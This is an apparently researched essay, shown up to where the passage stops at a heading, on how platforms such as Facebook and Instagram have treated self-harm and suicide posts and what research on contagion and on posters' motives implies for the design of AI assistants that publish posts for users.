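# What social media's handling of self-harm posts teaches about AI assistants that post for their users

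## Distressed posts, platform rules and assistants that post

A user tells an AI assistant to post a message on their social media account saying that they cannot go on. Publishing it is technically no different from posting holiday photographs, but the user may be thinking about suicide, so the company that designs the assistant needs a policy for such requests. The assistant could publish the message as written, ask the user what they mean, offer a helpline, suggest sending the message to one friend first, or decline.

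Social media companies have long had to make a similar choice about distressed posts, in which people express their own despair, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis traced Facebook's suicide prevention tools back more than ten years in *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*, a company announcement from March 2017. Posting assistants, AI systems that can publish to a user's accounts on request or on a schedule, have no such history.

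### Kinds of post

Self-harm means deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whether or not the person wants to die. A post about it is a sign of distress but not by itself a statement about suicide. Meta's current rule for Facebook and Instagram, *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, treats five common kinds of post differently from one another.

| Kind of post | What it contains | What Meta does |
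|---|---|---|
| Self-harm without suicidal intent | The person says they hurt themselves and do not want to die | Offers support resources and limits viewing to adults; removes any graphic image |
| Suicidal thoughts | Thoughts of dying, sometimes only hinted at through a meme or a dark quotation | Offers support resources and limits viewing to adults |
| Statement of intent | The person says they are going to attempt suicide | Offers resources, and contacts emergency services if staff fear immediate harm |
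| Recovery story | An account of a past crisis or past self-harm | Allows it; puts images such as healed scars behind a sensitivity screen (a blur or warning that viewers must click through) and limits them to adults |
| Encouragement of others | Promotion, instructions or coordination | Removes it, including fiction and memes |

Meta's rules depend less on whether the person wants to die than on whether the post contains graphic images. Meta puts written admissions of suicide and of self-injury in one category and offers resources for both. Intent becomes important when a staff member reads the post and judges how close the danger is. A written admission of self-harm can stay up, but Meta removes a graphic photograph of the same injury even if the person shared it to ask for help. Meta's definition of self-injury is also a little narrower than the clinical one. Its *Community Standards Enforcement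 Report* defines self-injury as the intentional and direct injuring of the body, with no mention of self-poisoning.

Real posts are hard to sort in this way. The Ringer's 2017 article *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* describes Alicia Raimundo, a mental health advocate from Toronto who posted song lyrics on Facebook. An acquaintance flagged the post as suicidal, and police came to her hotel room for a two-hour wellness check, a visit to someone thought to be in danger. Raimundo was not struggling that day. The following winter she did post suicidal thoughts, a friend reported them, and by her account Facebook did nothing. Facebook did not confirm her account, but both mistakes are easy to believe. A message saying that someone cannot go on could express exhaustion after a bad month, suicidal thoughts or an intention to act on them, and the words alone do not show which.

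### How platform practice developed

Facebook's early tools relied on users to report one another. TechRadar's *Facebook adds report system for suicidal friends* described a British scheme with the charity Samaritans, in which a worried friend filled in a form and Facebook's staff decided whether to call the police or pass the case to the charity. In December 2011 Facebook added a way for the person in distress to chat with a counsellor, which Donald (2011) described in *Facebook aims to help prevent suicide*. A friend clicked "report" beside the post and chose self-harm from a list of concerns. Facebook's safety team reviewed the post and sent it to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, an American helpline. If the concern seemed genuine, Facebook emailed the person who had posted, giving the helpline's number and a link to a confidential chat, and that person decided whether to respond.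 Facebook had no software that searched for suicidal posts. Its public policy manager, Fred Wolens, said an algorithm could misread too many of them.

Facebook, Twitter, Tumblr and YouTube adopted the same practices in 2013, in partnership with mental health experts, according to The Ringer. A year later, the charity Samaritans released Radar, an app that automatically alerted people when their friends' tweets suggested they might be at risk. Critics objected that stalkers and bullies could also use the alerts, and Samaritans suspended the app in less than a month.

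In March 2017 Callison-Burch and colleagues announced that Facebook was testing pattern recognition in the United States, based on posts that users had previously reported for suicide. The software could send a worrying post to reviewers even if nobody had reported it. They also extended the company's support tools to live video, where a number of people had broadcast their own deaths. In May Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, promised to add 3,000 people within a year to the 4,500 already reviewing posts, according to Reuters' *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017).

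The next change followed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017 after viewing suicide and self-harm material online. Her death became a public issue in Britain, and in February 2019 Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. At the inquest in 2022, the coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", as The Independent reported. The coroner then sent a formal report on preventing future deaths (Walker, 2022, *Molly Russell*) to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the British government. BBC News, in *Molly Russell*, listed the report's proposals, which included separate platforms for adults and children, age checks and a review of the algorithms that choose what users see. Unlike the friends' reports of 2011, which were about reaching the person who posted, these proposals are largely about what reaches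 a viewer.

Legislation has also mostly focused on protecting viewers. Section 184 of the UK's *Online Safety Act* (2023), in force since January 2024, makes it a crime to encourage or assist another person's serious self-harm. The offence requires intent, so someone who describes their own despair without meaning to lead others into self-harm does not commit it. Sharing another person's post with that intent can be an offence. The government made this a priority offence in December 2025. According to the regulator, Ofcom (2026), platforms must therefore assess the risk of such offences, take measures to reduce it and remove the illegal material quickly once they become aware of it. Platforms already had to protect children from this material, but the UK government argued that adults with mental health problems were equally at risk. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in June, merged suicide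 and self-harm into one kind of illegal harm for risk assessments, but the matching changes to its codes of practice are still to come.

Under section 184 of the Act, the provider of an internet service through which someone sends a message does not count as the message's sender. The section has no separate provision for software that drafts a message and sends it on instruction, and it is an open question whether an assistant's maker is such a provider.

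### The person posting and the people who see the post

Each of these rules has to deal with a conflict between the interests of the person posting and those of the people who may see the post. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described this conflict when he announced the 2019 ban in *Changes We're Making to Do More* (Mosseri, 2019). Until then, he wrote, Instagram had mostly tried to help the person sharing. It had allowed people to post admissions of self-harm because experts advised that doing so could bring them support. The experts Instagram consulted in 2019 still thought so, but they also advised that graphic images might unintentionally promote self-harm, even when the person posting was admitting to a struggle.

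Both pieces of advice can apply to a single post. A photograph may prompt a friend to come and help, but it may also distress a stranger or lead them to consider self-harm. The stranger may be harmed even if the poster is sincere, and removing the photograph may deprive the poster of the friend's help. Many of the platforms' tools are meant to keep a post visible to people who know its author but not to strangers. Instagram, for instance, stopped recommending images of healed scars but did not remove them, for fear of isolating people who had posted them as a cry for help.

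The balance between helping the poster and protecting readers can change within hours. Meta may take down a suicide note once it has confirmation of a suicide or an attempt. Presumably it waits because a friend who reads the note before then may still be able to help, while afterwards the main concern is protecting other readers. Meta's rules for live video follow similar reasoning.

### How an assistant publishes a post

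A posting assistant consists of a language model and software that can act on the user's accounts. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. A publishing tool might need the account, the text, any image and the time. When the user asks for a post, the model writes a draft. To publish it, the model produces a publishing call, which is a structured request with those inputs filled in. The software checks the call against the permissions the user has granted and passes it to the social network's programming interface, which returns a confirmation or an error. Some assistants can instead work through a web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an agent that navigated websites on its own computer and prompted the user to log in when necessary. Either way, the platform receives the finished text and little or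 nothing of the conversation that produced it.

Assistants often ask for approval between drafting a message and making the call that sends it. When ChatGPT sends texts through Apple's Messages app, it asks the user by default to approve the message and its recipients, but the user can switch this off for a particular chat. OpenAI warns that doing so removes the final review, iClarified (2026) reported. A developer who wanted to treat distressed drafts differently could do so in the model's reply during drafting, in the approval screen, or in a separate check on the call. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check of this kind for the company's always-on agents, though as a general safeguard.

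### Five differences from a platform

The assistant sees the draft before anyone else. A platform can show a prompt while someone is typing, but the tools of 2011 and 2017 started from a post that was already up, and the 2011 tools also needed a friend to notice it. A draft has not yet upset any readers, and the user can still change its wording, audience and timing. An assistant can ask whether the user would rather send it to one person than to four hundred. A platform that finds the post an hour later can still hide it or offer help, but some of those four hundred people will have read it. The drawback of stepping in at the draft stage is that nobody who might help has read the post yet.

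The assistant may also know the private conversation behind the post. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a help page for the same agents, says that they start with context from ChatGPT's memory of the user, and Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT can now search a user's message threads. Raimundo's song lyrics would have looked less worrying after an hour's talk about the band than after an hour's talk about hopelessness. Platforms also have some information beyond the post, since Meta may consider what a user has said elsewhere when it judges whether their posts could put others at risk, but an assistant could have far more. The amount will vary widely, because some requests arrive in a new conversation with no history, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT opens the message threads only when a request specifically seeks information from them. People may also confide less if they learn that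 what they said in private can affect what they are allowed to publish.

When the assistant decides whether to post, it can't see any replies from friends. Facebook built its early system on the belief that friends understand a post best; Wolens told Donald that friends were the only people likely to have a really good idea of what was going on. Friends can also act on what they read. Zachary Mallory, a crisis-line volunteer whom The Ringer interviewed, once posted about feeling suicidal. Mallory's boyfriend saw the post and sent a text, and the two talked on the phone at three in the morning until the danger had passed. An assistant that held back the post would have prevented this help. Friends' judgement has limits, though, and people who barely knew Mallory often reported posts that were meant to be encouraging.

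An assistant serves one user, who can usually post without it. A platform can remove a post from its service, but if an assistant declines to publish one, the user can copy the text into the app and publish it within a minute. A refusal therefore gives viewers little protection, and it may end a conversation in which the user was willing to talk. Viewers are also the platform's customers and the reason for many of its rules, whereas the assistant has no relationship with them. The distinction between platform and assistant is less clear where one company runs both, as Meta does now that it is putting its Muse agent into Instagram (Bell, 2026, *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram*), or where a user relies on the assistant because a disability makes the app hard to use.

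Finally, the assistant may act while the user is away. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) advertised agents for teams that run in the cloud and keep working when their users are not. Platforms have mostly dealt with people who had just pressed a button and were probably still looking at the screen, where they could see a question or a helpline number. But a user of an assistant might write a despairing message at midnight and schedule it for eight in the morning. By then they may feel better and regret it, or they may be in greater danger. The delay could be ordinary planning or a sign that the user does not want anyone to reach them before eight. If the assistant raises the matter at midnight, the user is there to answer, but if it waits until eight, the user may not see a question or a helpline number.

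## How seeing self-harm and suicide content affects viewers

Some people who read a distressed post will be at risk themselves. The main concern is contagion, a rise in suicidal behaviour among people exposed to the suicidal behaviour of others or to accounts of it. Most of the evidence for contagion comes from news coverage, because researchers can compare the dates of published reports with official records of deaths. Studies of social media are newer, and most rely on what people remember seeing and are willing to say about themselves.

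### Deaths after news reports

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that counted suicides in a whole population before and after news reports of suicide, leaving the weakest studies out of the main analysis. In 14 studies of celebrity deaths, suicides rose by 13% over the following weeks (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, roughly the range of values that fit the data). In 11 studies where the news had reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). Some of that 30% could be people who would otherwise have died by another method, but total suicides also rose, so a change of method can't account for all of it.

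The results were different for general reporting, which includes any news related to suicide, from the deaths of people who were not famous to articles about prevention. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, but the interval ran from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise, so it included no change. This is limited evidence that general reporting is harmless, because only five studies contributed, mostly from one part of the world, and they typically followed deaths for a single day. A rise too small to detect for one article could still matter in a week with fifty extra articles. The studies also counted harmful reports together with stories of recovery, so opposite effects may have cancelled out.

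Studies like these show whether deaths rose when coverage did, but not whether the people who died had seen the coverage. The results of the celebrity studies also varied widely, and studies that found little or no effect seemed to be missing from the literature, in which case 13% is too high. Three of the 14 studies concerned the same celebrity, and when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the most reliable of the three, the estimate fell to 10%. Even so, about 542 people a month died by suicide in the UK in 2018, and a 13% rise would mean around 70 more deaths a month, according to the University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020).

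### From celebrities to ordinary users

These figures do not apply directly to a distressed post. News of a celebrity's death reaches millions of people over several days, and many of them feel that they knew the person. The rise was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities, including some regional politicians most people would not recognise. The person who writes a distressed post is usually alive and has no public profile. The post may describe only thoughts, and a few hundred people may see it. The association was unclear for general reporting, which includes news about people who were not famous. But readers of a post may know the writer personally, and the news studies did not measure the effect of knowing the person.

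A video by a teenager who was not a celebrity drew wide publicity after the teenager's death in 2012. One study compared emergency department visits by Ontario children aged 11 to 17 before and after the publicity began. Visits for suicidal thoughts and self-harm rose over the years studied but did not change significantly at that point, according to a research review, *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021).

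Researchers can't measure the effect of a post with a small audience by counting deaths. At the British rate for 2018, a group of 400 people would have about one suicide every 25 years, which is too few to detect a 13% rise. Researchers who study ordinary posts therefore ask people about their own self-harm, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts.

### What viewers report

Between August 2017 and March 2018, 12 teenagers died by suicide in one Ohio county, an unusual concentration of deaths that epidemiologists call a cluster. In *Associations Between Social Media and Suicidal Behaviors During a Youth Suicide Cluster*, Swedo, Beauregard and colleagues surveyed the county's school pupils that spring and analysed 9,733 responses from those in their last six years of school. About two-thirds had seen posts about the cluster on social media, and 12% had posted about it themselves.

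Swedo and colleagues adjusted their results for earlier suicidal thoughts and attempts, the loss of a friend or relative to suicide, and characteristics such as sex and school year. After this adjustment, pupils who had seen posts had 1.3 times the odds of suicidal thoughts during the cluster (1.1 to 1.7) compared with pupils who had not. Seeing posts was not clearly linked to suicide attempts in the whole group. But among pupils with no suicidal history, those who had seen posts had 2.0 times the odds of suicidal thoughts and 1.6 times the odds of an attempt. This is a little surprising, because earlier research on news stories found the most harm in people who had already considered suicide. Pupils with a suicidal history may have been at high risk regardless of what they saw.

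Pupils who had posted about the cluster had 1.7 times the odds of a suicide attempt. That could easily be because pupils in more distress were more likely to post. *Relationship of Social and Behavioral Characteristics to Suicidality in Community Adolescents* describes the same pattern among Korean adolescents who self-harm. Those who had posted about self-harm were more likely to have been suicidal, but those who had only seen such posts were not.

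The Ohio survey questioned pupils only once, so it can't establish whether they felt suicidal before or after seeing the posts. A pupil who felt suicidal in October and looked for posts in November would give the same answers as one who saw the posts first. Swedo and colleagues also did not examine what the posts said, as *A Pilot Case-Control Study of the Social Media Activity* points out. The survey would have counted a tribute to a classmate and a detailed account of a death as the same exposure.

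Surveying the same people twice solves part of the timing problem. Florian Arendt, Sebastian Scherr and Dan Romer surveyed 729 American adults aged 18 to 29 in May and again in June 2018, before Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, people who had seen self-harm on Instagram by May were more likely than others to report harming themselves in June, even after the researchers allowed for earlier self-harm. They also reported more suicidal thoughts. Of those who had seen such posts, 32% said they had harmed themselves in the same or a very similar way as a result. That share is probably too high for young adults in general. The researchers recruited through gaming websites and told people the survey was partly about suicide, which may have attracted people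 with a personal interest in the subject. More than 80% of the participants were women.

*How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (Robinson, La Sala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,549 people, using quotas to match the national population by age, gender and area, and then adding extra young people. Of these respondents, 1,831 had seen self-harm or suicide content on social media. It worsened the mood of 63% of these viewers and improved the mood of 3%. Among respondents with a history of self-harm, 17% said they had harmed themselves because of something they had seen. These 91 people were about 5% of everyone who had seen such content. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reported a much higher figure in a British convenience sample, where 77% of people with a history of self-harm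 said that online content had led them to harm themselves more severely.

The questions differed, but much of the gap between 17% and 77% probably comes from who chose to answer. These percentages also depend on people correctly explaining their own behaviour. Someone may blame a post for self-harm that would have happened anyway, or may not notice that a post affected them.

### Evidence from following young people over time

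*Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026) uses data from Project Lift Up, a study that follows Americans who were between 13 and 22 when they joined. Researchers asked 2,197 participants twice, a year apart, whether they had visited or seen websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or extreme weight loss. About 18% said yes both times. Among participants who had not recently injured themselves at the first survey, the estimated chance of reporting self-injury at the second was 26% for those who reported such websites both times and 10% for those who reported them neither time. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 33% and 21%. Both comparisons adjust for earlier depression and anxiety.

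Although the study lasted a year, it does not always establish whether participants visited the websites before they injured themselves. Mitchell and colleagues asked about self-injury only in the previous two weeks, so a participant who had injured themselves a month before the first survey could count as not having done so. Participants also reported their later visits and later self-injury in the same survey, and either could have come first. Exposure most clearly came first for participants who reported visiting the websites only in the first survey, and they showed no significant increase in self-injury or suicidal thoughts. There were just 176 of them, though, and some may have stopped visiting because they felt better. These websites also differ greatly from a distressed post, whose author is usually not urging anyone to do anything.

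The other analysis Mitchell led shows more clearly that the exposure came before the attempt. It followed 2,098 participants who had never attempted suicide and surveyed them at the start, after one year and after two. Those who knew someone who had attempted suicide in the previous year had 2.8 times the odds of later making a first attempt, and 2.4 times after adjustment for depression, according to Psychiatric News' *Social Exposure to Suicide Attempts May Raise Suicide Risk in Youth*. The absolute risk was low in both groups, and epocrates' *Suicide attempts in youth networks precede risk for others* (2026) puts it at about 3% for those who knew of an attempt and 1% for those who did not.

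This is good evidence that suicide attempts follow one another within young people's social circles. It is weaker evidence about the effects of posts, because Mitchell's team did not ask whether participants had learned of the attempt online or in person. The team also did not measure conflict among friends or friendship quality, which could contribute to both attempts.

Knowing of an attempt did not make participants more likely to start having suicidal thoughts. Mitchell's team suggest that exposure may mainly affect people who are already vulnerable, by moving them closer to acting. In Ohio, by contrast, exposure was linked overall to suicidal thoughts but not to attempts. Seeing a post about a death is a different experience from knowing someone who has attempted suicide, so both results may be right, but they don't yet provide a single account of what exposure does.

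### People at risk see more of this content

The hardest problem for all these studies is that people already at risk look for self-harm content more than others do. In Robinson and colleagues' survey of young Australians, those who had experienced self-harm or suicidal thoughts had about seven times the odds of having searched for such content. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* similarly found that, even among 90 adults who were all at elevated risk, those who went online for reasons to do with suicide had more frequent suicidal thoughts than those who did not.

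In Mitchell and colleagues' study, people who visited the websites because they wanted privacy, were embarrassed to ask someone or knew nobody offline who could answer their questions were more likely to report visiting them again a year later. People who had come across the websites by accident were much less likely to. Comparing viewers with non-viewers therefore partly means comparing lonely people with people who have someone to talk to. Researchers can adjust for depression or past self-harm if they have measured it, but no survey measures everything that makes a person search for this material.

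Studying only people who saw self-harm content by accident doesn't settle whether the content lowers their mood, because their mood may affect what the platform shows them. *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, by Bear, Soneson and colleagues, reports a 2025 survey of 32,102 pupils in England. About a third of those who answered had come across self-harm content in the past month. Of these, 73% had only seen it without looking for it, most often because it appeared in their feed. Yet even these pupils were lonelier, more anxious and more depressed than pupils who had seen none. The content may have lowered their mood. It is also possible that they already felt low and lingered on sad posts, and that the platform's algorithm then recommended more.

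The true effect of seeing a post is therefore probably smaller than doubled or tripled odds would suggest, though it is unlikely to be zero. The news studies have their own weaknesses, but they avoid this one because they compare whole populations before and after a death, regardless of who chose to read about it. Since both kinds of study point towards harm, it is reasonable to believe that some content harms some viewers. Neither kind can show how much a single post adds to one person's risk.

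Measuring viewers at shorter intervals may help show how this content affects them. *Emotional Responses to Social Media and Non‐Suicidal Self‐Injury Among Adolescents* cites research by Hamilton and colleagues that found a link between viewing self-harm content and weekly measures of self-injury and the urge to self-injure. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, a Dartmouth project funded until June 2030 is studying how suicidal thoughts might spread through social media over short periods.

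### How content might lead to harm

Identification is one of three possible mechanisms that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe. Viewers who admire a person, or see them as similar to themselves, may come to see that person's response to distress as one they could share. The larger rise after entertainers' deaths fits this idea. *Online propagation of emotions* adds that contagion can depend on demographic similarity as well as fame. An ordinary user's followers are often the same age, at the same school or in the same kind of trouble, and may identify with that user more easily than with a film star.

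Another is normalisation, in which repeated exposure makes suicide or self-harm seem an ordinary way to cope with difficulties. A feed that shows someone twenty such posts in an evening is more likely to do this than one message from a friend. David Gunnell and Lucy Biddle, in an editorial on the meta-analysis, worry that when users repost and comment on news of a celebrity's death, people see it repeatedly, along with unregulated discussion of suicide. *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter* (Metzler, Baginski and colleagues, 2022) notes that even well-meant campaigns may make suicide seem normal if they stress how common it is without mentioning any solution. The direct evidence for normalisation is thin, since none of the studies described here tested whether viewers' beliefs about what is normal had changed.

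The last is knowledge of a method. A report that describes a method makes it come to mind more readily, and someone already considering suicide may then be more likely to choose it. The 30% rise in deaths by the reported method is the clearest support for any of the three. People who survive also imitate what they see. Of the 91 Australians who said they had harmed themselves because of online content, 69% had done so in the same or a similar way.

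### Stories of coping

Content about suicide may also protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of an alternative. According to Metzler and colleagues, the strongest evidence for it is for stories of hope, recovery and coping with a suicidal crisis, though some studies have also found lower suicide rates after more general prevention messages. Most of this research covers newspapers and broadcasts. It has the same weakness as the research on harm, since a fall in suicides after a hopeful article does not show that anyone at risk read it.

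Evidence closer to social media hints at something similar. Ohio pupils who had read online news about the cluster had slightly lower odds (0.8 times) of a suicide attempt than those who had not. Swedo and colleagues suggest that journalists may have been following guidelines on reporting suicide safely. Marchant and colleagues' review found that some young people who looked at self-harm images felt less alone, and in two studies people described viewing the images as an alternative to harming themselves.

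When Metzler and colleagues sorted tweets about suicide, they counted even a neutral or painful account as coping if it had some sense of recovery or mentioned an alternative to suicide. They put personal accounts of suicidal thoughts or attempts with no such element in a separate category, which would include many distressed posts. They cite preliminary evidence that posts in this second category may be protective. That evidence is too slight to justify encouraging such posts, but it does mean that a company can't assume a despairing post with nothing else of concern in it endangers the people who read it.

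### Features of a post that may change the risk

The studies of social media seldom recorded what the posts said, so the evidence about particular features is mostly indirect. The content also varies widely, which adds to the difficulty. Scherr's *Social media, self-harm, and suicide* divides it into explicit, implicit and ambivalent material.

Detail about method is the feature of these posts with the best evidence of harm to viewers. It is also the easiest to leave out, because people can say how they feel without it. Safe-communication guidelines, which advise people on writing about suicide with less risk to themselves and their readers, recommend avoiding it.

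The case against graphic images is weaker but still substantial. In the Instagram survey, 59% of those who had seen self-harm posts found them emotionally disturbing. In a German study of Instagram described by Marchant and colleagues, pictures of more severe self-harm wounds drew more comments. Most comments were neutral or kind, but getting more attention for a worse injury may give a person a reason to injure themselves more badly next time. Arendt called for more research on whether less graphic posts also do harm.

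A post that reaches more people will usually reach more vulnerable people. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite an American survey in which 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. At that rate, an audience of 400 adults would include about 16 of them, and the author would probably not know who most of them were. A private message to one friend avoids nearly all of this risk, unless the friend shares it. A public post can reach many more people than its author expected if other users repost it or an algorithm recommends it.

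The advice to choose a smaller audience has a possible drawback, because close friends may be the people most affected. *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?*, from the National Elf Service, summarises a 2026 meta-analysis by Gavan and colleagues that covered 59 groups of people and more than a million participants. People whose friends had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour had 3.2 times the odds of experiencing them too. The odds were 2.2 times as high for people whose peers had, and not significantly higher for people whose acquaintances had. The strength of the link did not differ significantly between exposure to someone's thoughts, self-harm, attempt or death, which is relevant to posts that describe only thoughts.

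But most of the studies surveyed people just once, only seven were of good quality, and friends often resemble each other or face the same troubles. Gavan and colleagues found no link with death by suicide. A separate study, however, found that people who had lost a household member to suicide had more than four times the risk of dying by suicide themselves, according to Psychiatric News' *Exposure to Suicide Raises Suicide Risk for Other Household Members*. Household members may also share genes, money problems and grief.

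The people a post may affect most are thus also those most able to help its author. Gavan and colleagues warn that confiding in friends about suicidal thoughts may sometimes increase the friends' own risk. Laura Hemming, who reviewed the work for the National Elf Service, was reluctant to turn this into advice that might stop people from seeking support. That caution seems right, because the figures come mostly from studies that can't separate the effect of being told from the effect of having a friend in crisis, and the crisis continues even if nobody hears about it. A friend who receives such a message may still need support.

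The age of the audience probably matters too. In Australia, the odds of saying that online content had led them to self-harm were four times as high for people aged 15 to 25 as for older adults. Youth suicides are two to four times as likely as adult suicides to be part of a cluster, according to *Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response*. A teenager's followers are likely to be teenagers, so the same post may be riskier on a 15-year-old's account than on a 50-year-old's.

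Signs of coping in a post may lower the risk to viewers. The post could mention a person who helped, a reason for waiting or a previous crisis that passed, and still be honest about how bad things are. But someone in crisis may have nothing like this to say, and a hopeful line they don't mean could lead friends to think the person is safe.

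## What posting does for the person in distress

Many people who self-harm tell nobody they know, yet some of them post about it where strangers can see. If an assistant that posts for users ignores what they hope to get from such a post, its response is unlikely to help.

### Why young people posted on Instagram

For *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere* (2020), Brown, Fischer and colleagues interviewed 59 young people who had posted pictures of their own self-injury on Instagram under German hashtags. Their average age was 16.7, and all had injured themselves in the past month. The researchers found them through posts from April 2016, almost three years before Instagram banned graphic images, and interviewed them in the app's chat so they could stay anonymous.

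The most common reason for posting a first picture was to connect with other people, which 34 of the 59 participants mentioned. Nine wanted to disclose something they hid in the rest of their lives, and nine were keeping a record of their injuries or their recovery. Six wanted to raise awareness, and four were copying accounts they followed. One participant wanted "ANYONE to realize how badly off I was", because nobody offline had noticed. A private journal might suit someone who wants a record, but it would not have let anyone know how badly off this participant was.

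All the participants had received both kind and unkind reactions. Other users had offered help to 29 of them, and 24 described harassment, in some cases being told to kill themselves. Negative comments had made 23 participants sad or angry. Only about 15% of those offered help thought the resulting conversations had helped. The rest mostly said that talking to people with similar problems felt good but changed nothing in the long term. No participant mentioned a reply that recommended professional help.

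In an earlier analysis of the pictures from which they drew their participants, Brown's team found that only 6.5% of comments were abusive. They suggest that participants over-reported abuse because it hurt so much. That may be true, but participants could also have reported accurately. At that rate, someone who receives ten comments has roughly an even chance of getting at least one abusive one.

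The interviews leave out people who had stopped using Instagram or did not want to talk. Of the 100 users the team approached, 41 declined or dropped out, and they may have had better or worse experiences than the rest.

### What patients posted around an episode of self-harm

Brown and colleagues chose people who had posted pictures of self-injury, so their interviews can't show how common such posts are among people who self-harm. In *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media*, Bye, Trevillion and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 362 patients aged 13 to 25 through a London mental health trust and followed them for six months. During that time 122 self-harmed, and 20 of these had images available from the day of an episode or the week before or after it.

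None of the 99 images showed self-harm. Four mentioned self-harm or suicide in words, mostly to encourage people to seek help. More than half conveyed positive emotions, with subjects such as music, outings and friends. Some expressed distress, including a written account of a recent crisis that one participant posted as an update for friends. Bye and colleagues interpreted these images as a way for participants to tell people about their distress rather than to ask for help, but they had no interviews to check this.

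They also suggest that young people may withdraw from social media on the day they self-harm, since only six images dated from that day. But six is about what one would expect if nothing had changed, because 46 images dated from the week before and 47 from the week after, which is between six and seven a day.

Participants chose which data to share, and nearly all the images came from Instagram, which by then removed graphic pictures. The researchers did not analyse private messages or videos, where people may be more open. Even so, an assistant would have had no reason to hesitate over most of what these patients posted in the week before they self-harmed.

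### How people reply

Much of the case for posting depends on somebody replying. In *The rate of reply and nature of responses to suicide-related posts*, O'Dea, Achilles and colleagues (2018) compared 127 tweets expressing suicidal thoughts or intentions with 123 other tweets from similar accounts. Of the suicide-related tweets, 81% received at least one reply, compared with 30% of the others. Half of the first replies to the suicide-related tweets arrived within four minutes.

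The team could read 87 of these first replies, and judged 62% of them potentially helpful because they urged the person not to go ahead, expressed care or asked what had happened. Another 23% dismissed the tweet or encouraged suicide, including six replies that encouraged suicide. None said where to find support. Some first replies were missing because the people who wrote them had deleted them, and the team did not assess whether the original tweets were sincere.

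Other researchers have found fewer replies. In *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* (Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues, 2024), only 63 of 471 tweets mentioning suicidal thoughts (13%) had a reply within 72 hours. The team collected the replies later and would have missed any that people had deleted, but deletion is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) covers 59,607 posts in a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. About 80% had at least one comment, but half of the comments were 11 words or fewer. Posts about milder distress may get fewer replies. In *Gender in the disclosure of loneliness on Twitter during COVID-19 lockdowns*, more than half of the tweets disclosing loneliness got no reply.

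Some evidence suggests that replies help. Kaminsky and colleagues used an algorithm to estimate people's suicide risk from their tweets. Over the three weeks after a suicidal tweet, the average score fell among people who had received a reply and did not clearly change among those who had not. But by the final week the two averages differed very little, at 0.72 and 0.74. The researchers also ran many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. And people who get replies may have more attentive friends, who would help them whether or not they tweeted.

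A randomised trial could address that last problem. *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)* (2023) describes one on RallyPoint, a network for American service members and veterans. The trial tests a way to encourage members to reply to posts that software has flagged as showing distress.

### Posting and self-injury on a peer-support app

In *Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App*, Kruzan, Whitlock and Bazarova (2021) compared what 268 users of TalkLife posted with whether they injured themselves. TalkLife is a free app on which people with mental health problems support one another. When software flagged a post as about self-injury, the app invited the user to fill in a short weekly survey. The researchers compared 697 completed surveys with the app's records for the week before each one. They counted a post as triggering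 if the user published it with a trigger warning.

Users who published more triggering posts had higher odds of reporting self-injury, with an odds ratio of 5.37 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 23.05). That ratio applies to one unit on a logarithmic scale, not to one extra post. Most users published few triggering posts and a small number published many, so Kruzan and colleagues converted the daily averages to logarithms, which compress large numbers more than small ones. They do not state which base they used. One unit means about 2.7 times as many posts with natural logarithms, and ten times as many with base 10. Zero has no logarithm, so they must also have adjusted the numbers for users who published no triggering posts. If they did this in the usual way, by adding one before taking natural logarithms, one unit is the difference between no triggering posts and about 1.7 a day.

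The interval is very wide, so the link could be slight or very strong. If someone has a 20% chance of self-injury in a given week, an odds ratio of 5.37 would raise it to 57%, but the ends of the interval correspond to 24% and 85%. Kruzan and colleagues, who describe the work as exploratory, also started with 31 variables and dropped those that predicted little, which tends to exaggerate the remaining associations.

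Even a precise figure would not show that posting led to self-injury. As in the Ohio survey, the order of events is unknown, because the weekly questions did not cover the day of the injury. A bad week could also lead a person both to post and to self-injure. Kruzan and colleagues suggest that an app could treat triggering posts as a reason to check on the user, which makes sense whether the posts cause self-injury or are only a sign of risk.

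More active users of the app had lower odds of reporting thoughts of self-injury, though the paper gives the odds ratio as 0.25 in its abstract and 0.64 in its results. Activity did not predict self-injury itself.

### Support, attention and competition

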